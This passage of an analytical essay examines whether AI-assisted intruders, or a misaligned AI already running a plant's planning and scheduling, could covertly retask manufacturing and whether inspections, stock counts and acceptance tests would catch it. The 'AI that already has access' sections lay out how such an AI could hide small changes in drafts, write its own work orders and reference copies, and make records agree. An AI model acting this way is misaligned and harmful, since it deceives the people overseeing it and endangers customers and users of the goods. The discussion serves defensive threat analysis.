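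Claude explained an industrial gateway to an intruder who hadn't known it was there. Help Net Security describes this as the moment when the knowledge gap began to close, but that is true only of finding the equipment. The gateway is a commercial product with public documentation, so Claude could recognize it without knowing anything about Monterrey's pumps. If one of the passwords had worked, the intruder would still have had to learn which values controlled which pumps and what would happen if they changed.

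The case matters more for the kinds of retasking that don't depend on process knowledge. A model that can pick out one gateway in a large office network could presumably pick out the server that holds a factory's production orders. OpenAI's models sorted the stolen data into structured reports in Spanish. An intruder could use the same help to slip a plausible order into a busy schedule.

### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

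In August 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned that intruders were using AI to write scripts for attacking Siemens S7 controllers, the family of PLCs that Stuxnet targeted. According to their report, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the scripts can read and change a controller's memory, configuration and program, and they imitate ordinary monitoring tools. The agencies say AI has dramatically reduced the expertise and time needed to build such attack scripts.

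The intruders look for controllers that are exposed to the internet or poorly separated from other networks. Manufacturing is one of the six sectors they target most. The agencies say the defense industry also uses these controllers and could become a target, but they don't report an attack on a weapons plant.

The agencies also do not describe any damage. They think the intruders are testing their tools and learning about particular sites to prepare for disruption later. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, a summary by the university-based Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, likewise separates this activity from confirmed destructive attacks. The warning is therefore good evidence that AI helps intruders send commands to controllers, but it provides little evidence about whether they could get a chosen result.

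The intruders' ability to read the controllers may matter more for retasking than their ability to change them. The agencies list process recipes, control strategies and plant configurations, which are all written process knowledge, among the data at risk. Someone who copied the curing oven's program would see the temperature the engineers chose, the limits they set and the order of the steps. That could replace some of the months of research that Dragos thinks a working ZionSiphon would need, and AI could plausibly help interpret the program. The advisory gives no example of intruders doing this successfully.

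Reading data from industrial devices also seems to be much more common than changing it. The network company Cato Networks, cited by Help Net Security, counted more than 235,000 automated read requests to industrial devices at 14,426 internet addresses between September and November 2025. All the attempts to write new values came from a single machine. Many of the read requests may only have been scans to see which devices would answer.

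### Tests in a laboratory and agents outside it

AI models have got further in simulated plants than they are known to have got in real ones. SecurityWeek reports that models met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated OT laboratory run by Booz Allen, a US consulting firm and government contractor. The models started from a breach at the edge of the network and reached the industrial control network.

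This result is stronger evidence about intrusion than Monterrey's, because the models reached the control network. It is harder to apply to a working factory, because laboratories of this kind often leave out the people who would defend a real network and the operators who would notice a cold room getting warm. Booz Allen also sells cybersecurity services, so it benefits when the threat looks serious. Reaching a control network is also only the first step toward making a different product.

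In 2026, AI agents also broke into real organizations while their developers were testing them. The most prominent case was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July. Hugging Face has no production line, and there appears to be no public report of such an agent reaching a factory's controllers.

### AI that already has access

An AI system that a manufacturer already uses in production doesn't have to break in. The drone plant might use one to plan what to make and which parts to buy, another to schedule jobs in the MES, and a third to write programs for the controllers.

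Each job allows a different kind of retasking. A planning system could raise the order from 500 drones to 600 and buy 400 more motors in the same step, so that the parts matched the false order. A scheduling system could assign another model's recipe to 100 of the drones. A programming system could write the oven's temperature into the code that engineers load. If a single AI did all three jobs, it could keep the changes consistent with one another.

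The plant would also supply the process knowledge the AI needs to schedule jobs and program an oven well, including recipes, past readings and records of what went wrong. Its users would correct it too. If it suggested 110°C and the frames cracked, an engineer would tell it so and might explain why. An outside intruder wouldn't get this feedback. A failed experiment by the AI would also look like an ordinary mistake.

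According to Help Net Security, Kaspersky's researchers think industrial companies are already taking OT problems to public AI models, and that attackers will eventually benefit from the knowledge that accumulates there. That prediction depends partly on whether AI companies train their models on customers' conversations. Models could pick up general engineering knowledge this way more easily than the details of one plant. But a misaligned AI inside the plant wouldn't need to remember anything from other customers, because it would have access to the plant's details.

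How much such a system could do depends on what the plant allows.

| What the AI may do | What it could attempt | What would have to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read data and give advice | Recommend a setting that suits its own purpose | An engineer trusts the advice |
| Draft orders, schedules or programs for approval | Include a small change in a long draft | The approver misses it |
| Change settings within fixed limits | Shift production as far as the limits allow | Nobody asks why the settings moved |
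| Change anything its account can reach | Any change that software alone can make | Nobody checks its work independently |

Requiring a person's approval works well as a safeguard when the approver can judge the change. Anyone with the army's contract can spot an order for 600 units when the contract says 500. A temperature in a controller program is harder to judge, because the approver has to know why 120°C was right. Approval also takes time. If the scheduling system proposed 300 changes in an eight-hour shift and each took a minute to check, the approver would spend five hours on them. Many managers would start approving changes in batches, and a small alteration would then be easiest to slip through.

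Most of the warning signs in the August advisory would not expose a system like this. The agencies tell plants to look for connections from computers that engineers don't normally use, activity outside working hours, and changes with no matching work order. An approved AI would connect from an approved computer during working hours, and if it also wrote the work orders, every change would have one. The agencies also recommend comparing the controllers' software with a trusted copy, but that wouldn't help if the AI had written the copy.

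The advice is sound for the threat it addresses, outsiders with scripts, and parts of it can be adapted to AI systems. A plant could have a person write the work orders and give the AI no access to them, so that a change without an order would stand out again. The agencies also warn that owners may not realize how exposed their controllers are when contractors have remote access. The same warning would apply to an AI system that a vendor runs from its own servers.

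Authorized access doesn't remove the physical constraints, since someone would still have to collect the extra drones.

### Is knowledge still the barrier?

The argument that a lack of process knowledge still holds attackers back rests mainly on how little they have achieved. CyberScoop reports that Dragos counts fewer than ten publicly known pieces of malware that can threaten industrial control systems. Kaspersky's researchers call many recent attempts "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

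Reports from victims support the same conclusion. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) counts 163 incidents that victims publicly confirmed in three months. The factory cases it describes in detail are mostly stoppages. At one of Foxconn's Wisconsin plants, workers went back to pen and paper and then went home. An attack on the Australian company Mackay Sugar shut down milling at two of its mills. Elsewhere, intruders changed equipment settings at Polish water plants and the fuel levels displayed at US gas stations. These were simple changes, and none produced a different product.

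Someone who knows the equipment can misuse its controls without malware, as whoever destroyed the food plant's compressors apparently did. The small number of working malware samples is therefore only limited reassurance. Lists of confirmed incidents also miss any change that nobody noticed.

Attacks on control systems seem to be increasing. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) reports an unprecedented concentration of publications about them that quarter. This could partly reflect more interest from researchers, but Kaspersky also saw more victim-confirmed attacks intended to cause physical damage.

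Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Manufacturing Business Technology's *Malware Targets Unique Elements of Industrial Control Systems* that AI has cut the time to develop industrial malware from months to days. His example is ZionSiphon, which an AI may well have written in days. But ZionSiphon doesn't work, and Dragos thinks it would need months more effort, so it doesn't show that AI can produce working industrial malware in days.

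Monterrey and the August advisory are better evidence for his view. Dragos concludes from Monterrey that current models offer no new industrial capability, but that attackers need less knowledge of industrial systems as the models improve. These claims are consistent if general knowledge is separated from knowledge of one plant. A model can already explain what a gateway does or how carbon dioxide refrigeration works, but it can't identify the valves in a particular building unless somebody provides the drawings or it collects the data itself.

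Plant-specific knowledge probably remains the main obstacle for an outside intruder who wants to change a specification or make a new product, although AI should make stolen drawings and programs quicker to understand. It was never much of an obstacle to ordering extra units of an existing drone, which depends more on parts and people. An AI that already plans or programs a plant's production may face almost no knowledge barrier.

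In Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026), Benny Czarny, who runs the security company OPSWAT, says the real lesson of the August warning is to stop giving attackers a path to critical systems. This is the usual remedy, but it addresses only outsiders. A plant that uses an AI to run its schedule has deliberately given that AI a path to those systems.

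## Whether changed output would be noticed

Even an AI that runs a plant's schedule would have to get its changes past the people who build, count, test and use the goods. In the drone plant these are the line staff, the engineers who watch process statistics, the inspectors, the storekeepers and buyers, the army's acceptance testers and the pilots. Some of them handle the product or keep their own records, but others see only figures from software that an intruder may have altered.

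### Line staff

Workers see the product, the parts in their trays and the length of their shifts. Someone who solders motors all day would notice a motor of the wrong size or an unexplained Saturday shift, and software can't hide either. But workers get their instructions from the MES, so a request for a familiar model would look like a normal job.

Rahman and Shafae point out that machine operators in highly automated shops mostly load, set up and unload several machines, and may not know a part's specification well enough to notice a small change in its dimensions.

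Workers who notice a change may keep quiet or attribute it to an accident, as the engineering students with the calipers did. Rahman and Shafae describe an operator who sees odd data and doesn't report it for fear of blame. They cite research in which 45% of enterprises had employees who concealed cybersecurity incidents.

### Process statistics

Engineers often plot measurements from the production line on a control chart, which has a center line at the usual average and a limit on either side. A point outside the limits is a reason to look for a cause.

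Suppose staff weigh five drones an hour and average the results. A drone normally weighs 800 g with a standard deviation of 10 g, so the average of five has a standard deviation of about 4.5 g. Limits set at three times that value are about 13 g above and below 800 g. A battery 20 g heavier than usual would push about 93% of the hourly averages over the limit, and staff would probably know within an hour or two. A 5 g increase would push only about 3% of them over, or one every 33 hours on average, and a line as fast as Vyrii's would finish all 500 drones in 25 hours.

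Many plants use these charts badly. According to Rahman and Shafae, some apply limits only to the day shift, and many operators and managers can't read the charts. Some plants chart only the average, which would stay at 800 g if half the drones were 20 g too heavy and half 20 g too light. Only a chart of the spread would show the change.

Even a well-kept control chart only compares a process with its own past, so an extra 100 drones of the usual model would look normal on it. If someone altered a recipe before the first batch, the chart would settle around the wrong value. The measurements also usually travel over the plant's network, unless someone weighs the drones on a separate scale and writes the results down.

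Some changes leave physical evidence. A hot rolling mill squeezes metal bars through 10 to 30 stations, whose rollers must run at matched speeds. A wrong speed at one station can stretch the bar or spoil its surface. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Cyber-Physical Taint Analysis in Multi-stage Manufacturing Systems (MMS)* to argue that electrical and product-quality signals could reveal attacks that ordinary quality controls miss. They tested a single 40-watt motor and assume that nobody has tampered with the sensors. Their argument fits sabotage better than retasking, since an intruder who wants usable goods will try to avoid visible defects.

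### Inspection

Inspectors measure features chosen in advance. A coordinate measuring machine touches a part with a probe at programmed points to work out its dimensions. Rahman and Shafae give the example of a piston engine's connecting rod, on which the machine checks the position and size of the holes. If an altered design added a slot elsewhere, the machine would still pass the rod. A 3D scanner that records the whole surface would be more likely to detect the slot, provided it compares the part with the correct design.

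Inspection equipment often takes its reference from the same design files as the machines that make the part. If an intruder alters the shared file, the part matches the altered reference and passes inspection. An inspector who checked the part against a signed paper drawing would catch the change.

Rahman and Shafae recommend some randomness in what inspectors check and when, so that someone who knows the routine can't predict it.

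### Parts and purchases

Storekeepers and buyers don't measure quality, but extra drones are hard to hide from their counts because every drone uses up parts. Suppose the plant secretly builds 50 drones on top of the army's 500. Each has four motors, so the purchasing department must account for 200 more motors. An auditor can add purchases to the opening stock, subtract the motors recorded as used or scrapped, and compare the result with the number on the shelf.

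| Motors | No extra drones | 50 extra, motors taken from stock | 50 extra, motors bought for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| In stock at the start | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Bought, from the supplier's invoices | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,200 |
| Used in the 500 recorded drones | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Scrapped | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Should be left | 260 | 260 | 460 |
| Actually on the shelf | 260 | 60 | 260 |
| Missing | 0 | 200 | 200 |

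Buying more motors would replace the missing stock but would not account for it. False scrap records could account for it on paper, but recorded scrap would rise from 40 motors to 240, and anyone who checked the scrap bin would find only 40. There would be the same discrepancy in frames and batteries.

The check works only if a person counts the stock on the shelf and the supplier provides the purchase figure, since an intruder could alter the plant's own records of both.

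Small shortages can still go unnoticed. If the storekeeper's count of 2,000 motors is usually accurate to within 1%, a shortage of 20 is not unusual, and 20 motors are enough for five drones.

### Acceptance tests

The army can choose which drones to test, use its own instruments and compare the results with its own copy of the contract, so none of the data needs to pass through the plant. Customers usually test only a sample, because testing every unit is often impractical. At ten minutes per test flight, flying all 500 drones would take more than 83 hours, and test-firing an artillery shell destroys it.

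If a fraction *f* of a large lot is altered, the chance that one randomly chosen unit is normal is 1 − *f*. The chance that *n* units are all normal is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one altered unit is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% of a lot is altered and 32 randomly chosen units are tested, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered unit is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. If 1% is altered, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99³², or about 28%.

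| Share of the lot altered | Chance that 32 tests catch one | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 59 |
| 1% | 28% | 299 |

The odds of noticing altered output improve if the army keeps testing. If 1% of every lot is altered and the army tests 32 units from each of ten lots, it has a 96% chance of catching at least one altered unit.

The formula assumes that the test always detects an altered unit. If the test does not measure what was altered, the chance of detection is zero however many units the army flies. For example, a flight test does not measure how long a weaker frame will last. If the test detects an altered drone one time in five, alterations in 5% of drones are as hard to catch as alterations in 1% with a perfect test.

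The army could also catch an altered drone without realizing that it had been altered. If 2% of the plant's drones are faulty anyway, a sample of 32 has a 48% chance of including at least one ordinary faulty drone, so the army might send the altered one back as just another fault.

### The user

Pilots see how the drones behave in use, and an intruder in the factory can't change that evidence afterwards. But the evidence comes late, and a failure in the field has many possible causes. A pilot whose drone crashes will probably suspect jamming, a flat battery or his own mistake before he suspects the factory. Ordinary centrifuge breakages masked the damage from Stuxnet in the same way.

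Users also won't discover flaws in properties they never need. A submarine hull's extra toughness matters in a collision, so a crew could serve for years without finding out that the steel is weak. Likewise, a drone with altered firmware might fly normally until a particular situation arises.

### Which changes are hardest to hide

The table sets the forms of retasking against each check.

| Who could notice | Extra units | Another existing model | Changed specification | Altered software in the product | New product |
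|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line staff | If the hours look odd | They see it but may not question it | Rarely | No | Yes |
| Process statistics | No | No | If a charted value moves | No | Yes |
| Inspection | No | With a separate copy of the order | If it measures the altered property | Only by reading the software | Yes |
| Stock and purchasing counts | Yes | Yes | If a part changes | No | Yes |
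| Acceptance test | No | Yes | If it measures the altered property | If it covers the changed behavior, or reads the software | Yes |
| User | No | Yes | Perhaps, after a failure | Perhaps, in use | Yes |

Extra units have no defects for a test to find, but people can notice the parts and working hours they use and the space they take up until somebody collects them. A new product can be noticed in the same ways, and it also looks wrong to nearly everyone who handles it. Even if the intruder diverted the new product before delivery, the army would be short of the drones the line should have been making.

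Changed specifications and altered software are easier to hide because the number of drones stays the same, and usually the parts do too. Someone would have to measure the right property to notice either change. An inspector could detect a changed curing temperature by breaking a few frames and comparing their strength with the contract requirement, and altered firmware by comparing the drone's memory with a clean copy. Neither test is difficult, but someone has to plan it in advance and pay for it.

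### Steel for US submarines

Steel that fails its specification can go unnoticed for decades. Bradken is the US Navy's leading supplier of high-yield steel castings for submarines, which contractors build into the hulls. The Navy sets standards for the castings' strength and toughness, and the laboratory at Bradken's Tacoma foundry tested the steel. Over 32 years, the director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, falsified results to hide failed tests.

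According to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022), the lab director falsified test results for more than 240 productions of steel, about half the castings the foundry made for the Navy. The castings went into 30 submarines. The judge called it "a crime of pride and ego" and sentenced her to 30 months in prison.

In May 2017 a laboratory employee at Bradken discovered that someone had altered test cards, and found other discrepancies in the company's records. According to court filings, there is no evidence that management knew before then. Bradken told the Navy about the findings but then made misleading statements suggesting that the discrepancies were not fraud, according to the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020). Those statements hindered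 the Navy's investigation.

The Navy has spent nearly $14 million, including 50,000 hours of engineering work, on assessing the parts and the risk to the submarines.

The laboratory's tests apparently worked, since Thomas had failures to hide, but one person could change a result before it reached the customer. Retesting a few castings at another laboratory would probably have exposed her. If half the castings were bad, the chance that ten chosen at random would all pass is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. This assumes the second laboratory would have failed the same steel, which is less certain for borderline results.

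### Kobe Steel's test data

Kobe Steel, a Japanese metals producer, falsified data on a much larger scale. Staff changed inspection results to match customers' specifications, or invented results for products nobody had measured. Kobe Steel (2018) counted 525 affected customers by October 2017 and another 163 after that. The products included aluminum parts for aircraft and cars. The company published investigators' findings in March 2018. According to Business Standard, several people testified that the cheating began in the 1970s or earlier.

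In June 2016 Kobe Steel learned that a subsidiary had broken the law on industrial standards. It set up a quality section at head office that November, and in April 2017 the section began checking whether goods met customers' specifications as well as legal standards. That August head office told the whole group to inspect its own records for the past year. The aluminum and copper division started early and had found misconduct at four of its sites by the end of the month, according to the company's *Timeline of Key Events* (2018).

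Kobe Steel (2017) explains that staff compared the test reports that customers received with the raw test data, and the customers' specifications with the company's own testing instructions. The departments that did the testing stayed out of this work as far as possible. Even so, somebody at one aluminum plant interfered with the inspection, and the company handed the investigation to a committee of outside lawyers.

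Customers had not noticed the problem from using the goods. Some employees judged quality by whether customers complained, and falsified data within a range they thought would avoid complaints. Many of the goods may have been usable. By March 2018 the company had completed safety checks for 520 of the first 525 customers. At some plants, staff also falsified results for goods that had missed an internal standard stricter than the customer's, so some of these goods may have met the contract.

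### Why insiders had it easier

Thomas and the Kobe Steel staff hid poor results and did not set out to make something different, so neither case was covert retasking. The cases are evidence only of how long a false record can survive, and because both were eventually discovered, they can't show how common such fraud is. Still, they suggest that a customer who relies on the supplier's test results may not notice a changed specification for decades.

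Staff at Kobe Steel had advantages that a remote intruder would lack. Those who collected test data could falsify it, and in some factories the quality assurance or manufacturing department could change results already in the system. Staff also knew which shortfalls customers would tolerate, from years of developing products with them and handling their complaints.

Dozens of people at Kobe Steel, including managers, took part in falsifying data, and some later supervised others who did the same. The company says two executives who had worked at the plants knew about it and didn't tell the head of their division. At Bradken, the person with the most authority over the results falsified them. An intruder working through the network could not persuade a suspicious employee to keep quiet, and one question to the laboratory might reveal that its records no longer matched what the staff remembered.

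An intruder might erase the evidence more thoroughly, though. The investigators at Kobe Steel succeeded because the raw data still existed, and the Bradken employee could see that somebody had altered the cards. If the test machine, the raw data and the report were all on one network, someone with enough access could change them together. Paper copies or a log on a separate computer would prevent this.

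An AI that a plant has authorized to manage its test records would share some features of both positions. Like the Kobe Steel staff, it would have permission to edit results. It could also make every electronic copy agree and answer a customer's questions about an odd figure. But it would have no accomplices in the laboratory, and a technician who remembered breaking a sample at too low a load could contradict it.

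### Automated plants

Both companies turned to software to prevent another fraud. Bradken introduced a laboratory information system with anti-fraud controls and created new posts to oversee testing. In *Key Facts Revealed by the Independent Investigation Committee’s Investigation* (2018), Kobe Steel promises to automate testing and inspection and, as far as possible, to stop one person from entering data alone.

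Recording test results automatically is a sensible response to dishonest staff, because it removes the step at which they changed the numbers. But fewer people then see a result before it enters the system. Against an intruder who controls that system, a technician who reads a gauge and writes down the value may be more useful than an automatic record. To guard against both, a plant could record results automatically and have another laboratory retest a few units.

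Automation can also make several checks fail at once. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the six checks each have a 30% chance of noticing a particular change and work independently. The chance that at least one notices is:

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%

Now suppose that the staff's instructions, the process statistics, the inspection results and the stock records all come from one compromised system, so none of the four can notice anything. The acceptance test and the user remain:

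1 − 0.7² = 51%

The plant still has six checks on paper, which may be why managers would feel safer than they are.

Rahman and Shafae add that software trained to recognize normal behavior can come to accept a gradual change as normal. They also expect skills to fade as inspection becomes automated, which would leave fewer staff able to question an odd result.

Automation helps auditors because a machine that records every screw and every motor's serial number produces far more data than a person with a clipboard. If the plant sends a copy of these records to a computer that the production systems can't change, an auditor can check each serial number against the supplier's list, which makes 200 unexplained motors easier to find.

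### Production under pressure

A plant in a hurry tends to test less, which makes altered output less likely to be noticed. If the army needed its drones the same day and tested ten instead of 32, it would be half as likely to catch an alteration in 5% of them.

Kobe Steel provides the best evidence of how delivery pressure affects inspection. The company describes plants that accepted orders without properly checking whether they could meet the specifications, while managers pressed them to keep machines busy and deliver on time. Staff who found that goods fell short then had to choose between missing the delivery target and altering the test results. Some decided on their own that certain tests were unnecessary, and skipped them or made up the results.

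That pressure was commercial. In wartime the temptation would probably be stronger, since a late delivery could cost lives, but customers would also care more about whether the weapons work. The Army's new shell plant in Mesquite is a small piece of evidence that urgency doesn't always lower standards. The Army was far behind its production goal, but by Vandiver's account none of the plant's shells had met the specifications, so somebody was evidently still measuring them.

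Counting parts is also less likely to reveal the secret drones when production volume is high. The 50 secret drones need 200 motors, which is 10% of the motors in an order for 500 drones but 1% of those in an order for 5,000. Neros makes about 1,000 drones a week, so after five weeks the missing motors would fall within an ordinary counting error. Wartime buyers may also switch suppliers often and accept substitute parts, which makes the records messier. The number of drones an intruder could hide therefore grows with the plant's output, even if the percentage does not.

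Pilots at the front use drones soon after delivery, so they could report strange behavior within days. But an attack drone usually destroys itself when it hits its target, along with the firmware an investigator would want to read. The army would have to set aside some unflown drones from each delivery to have anything to compare.
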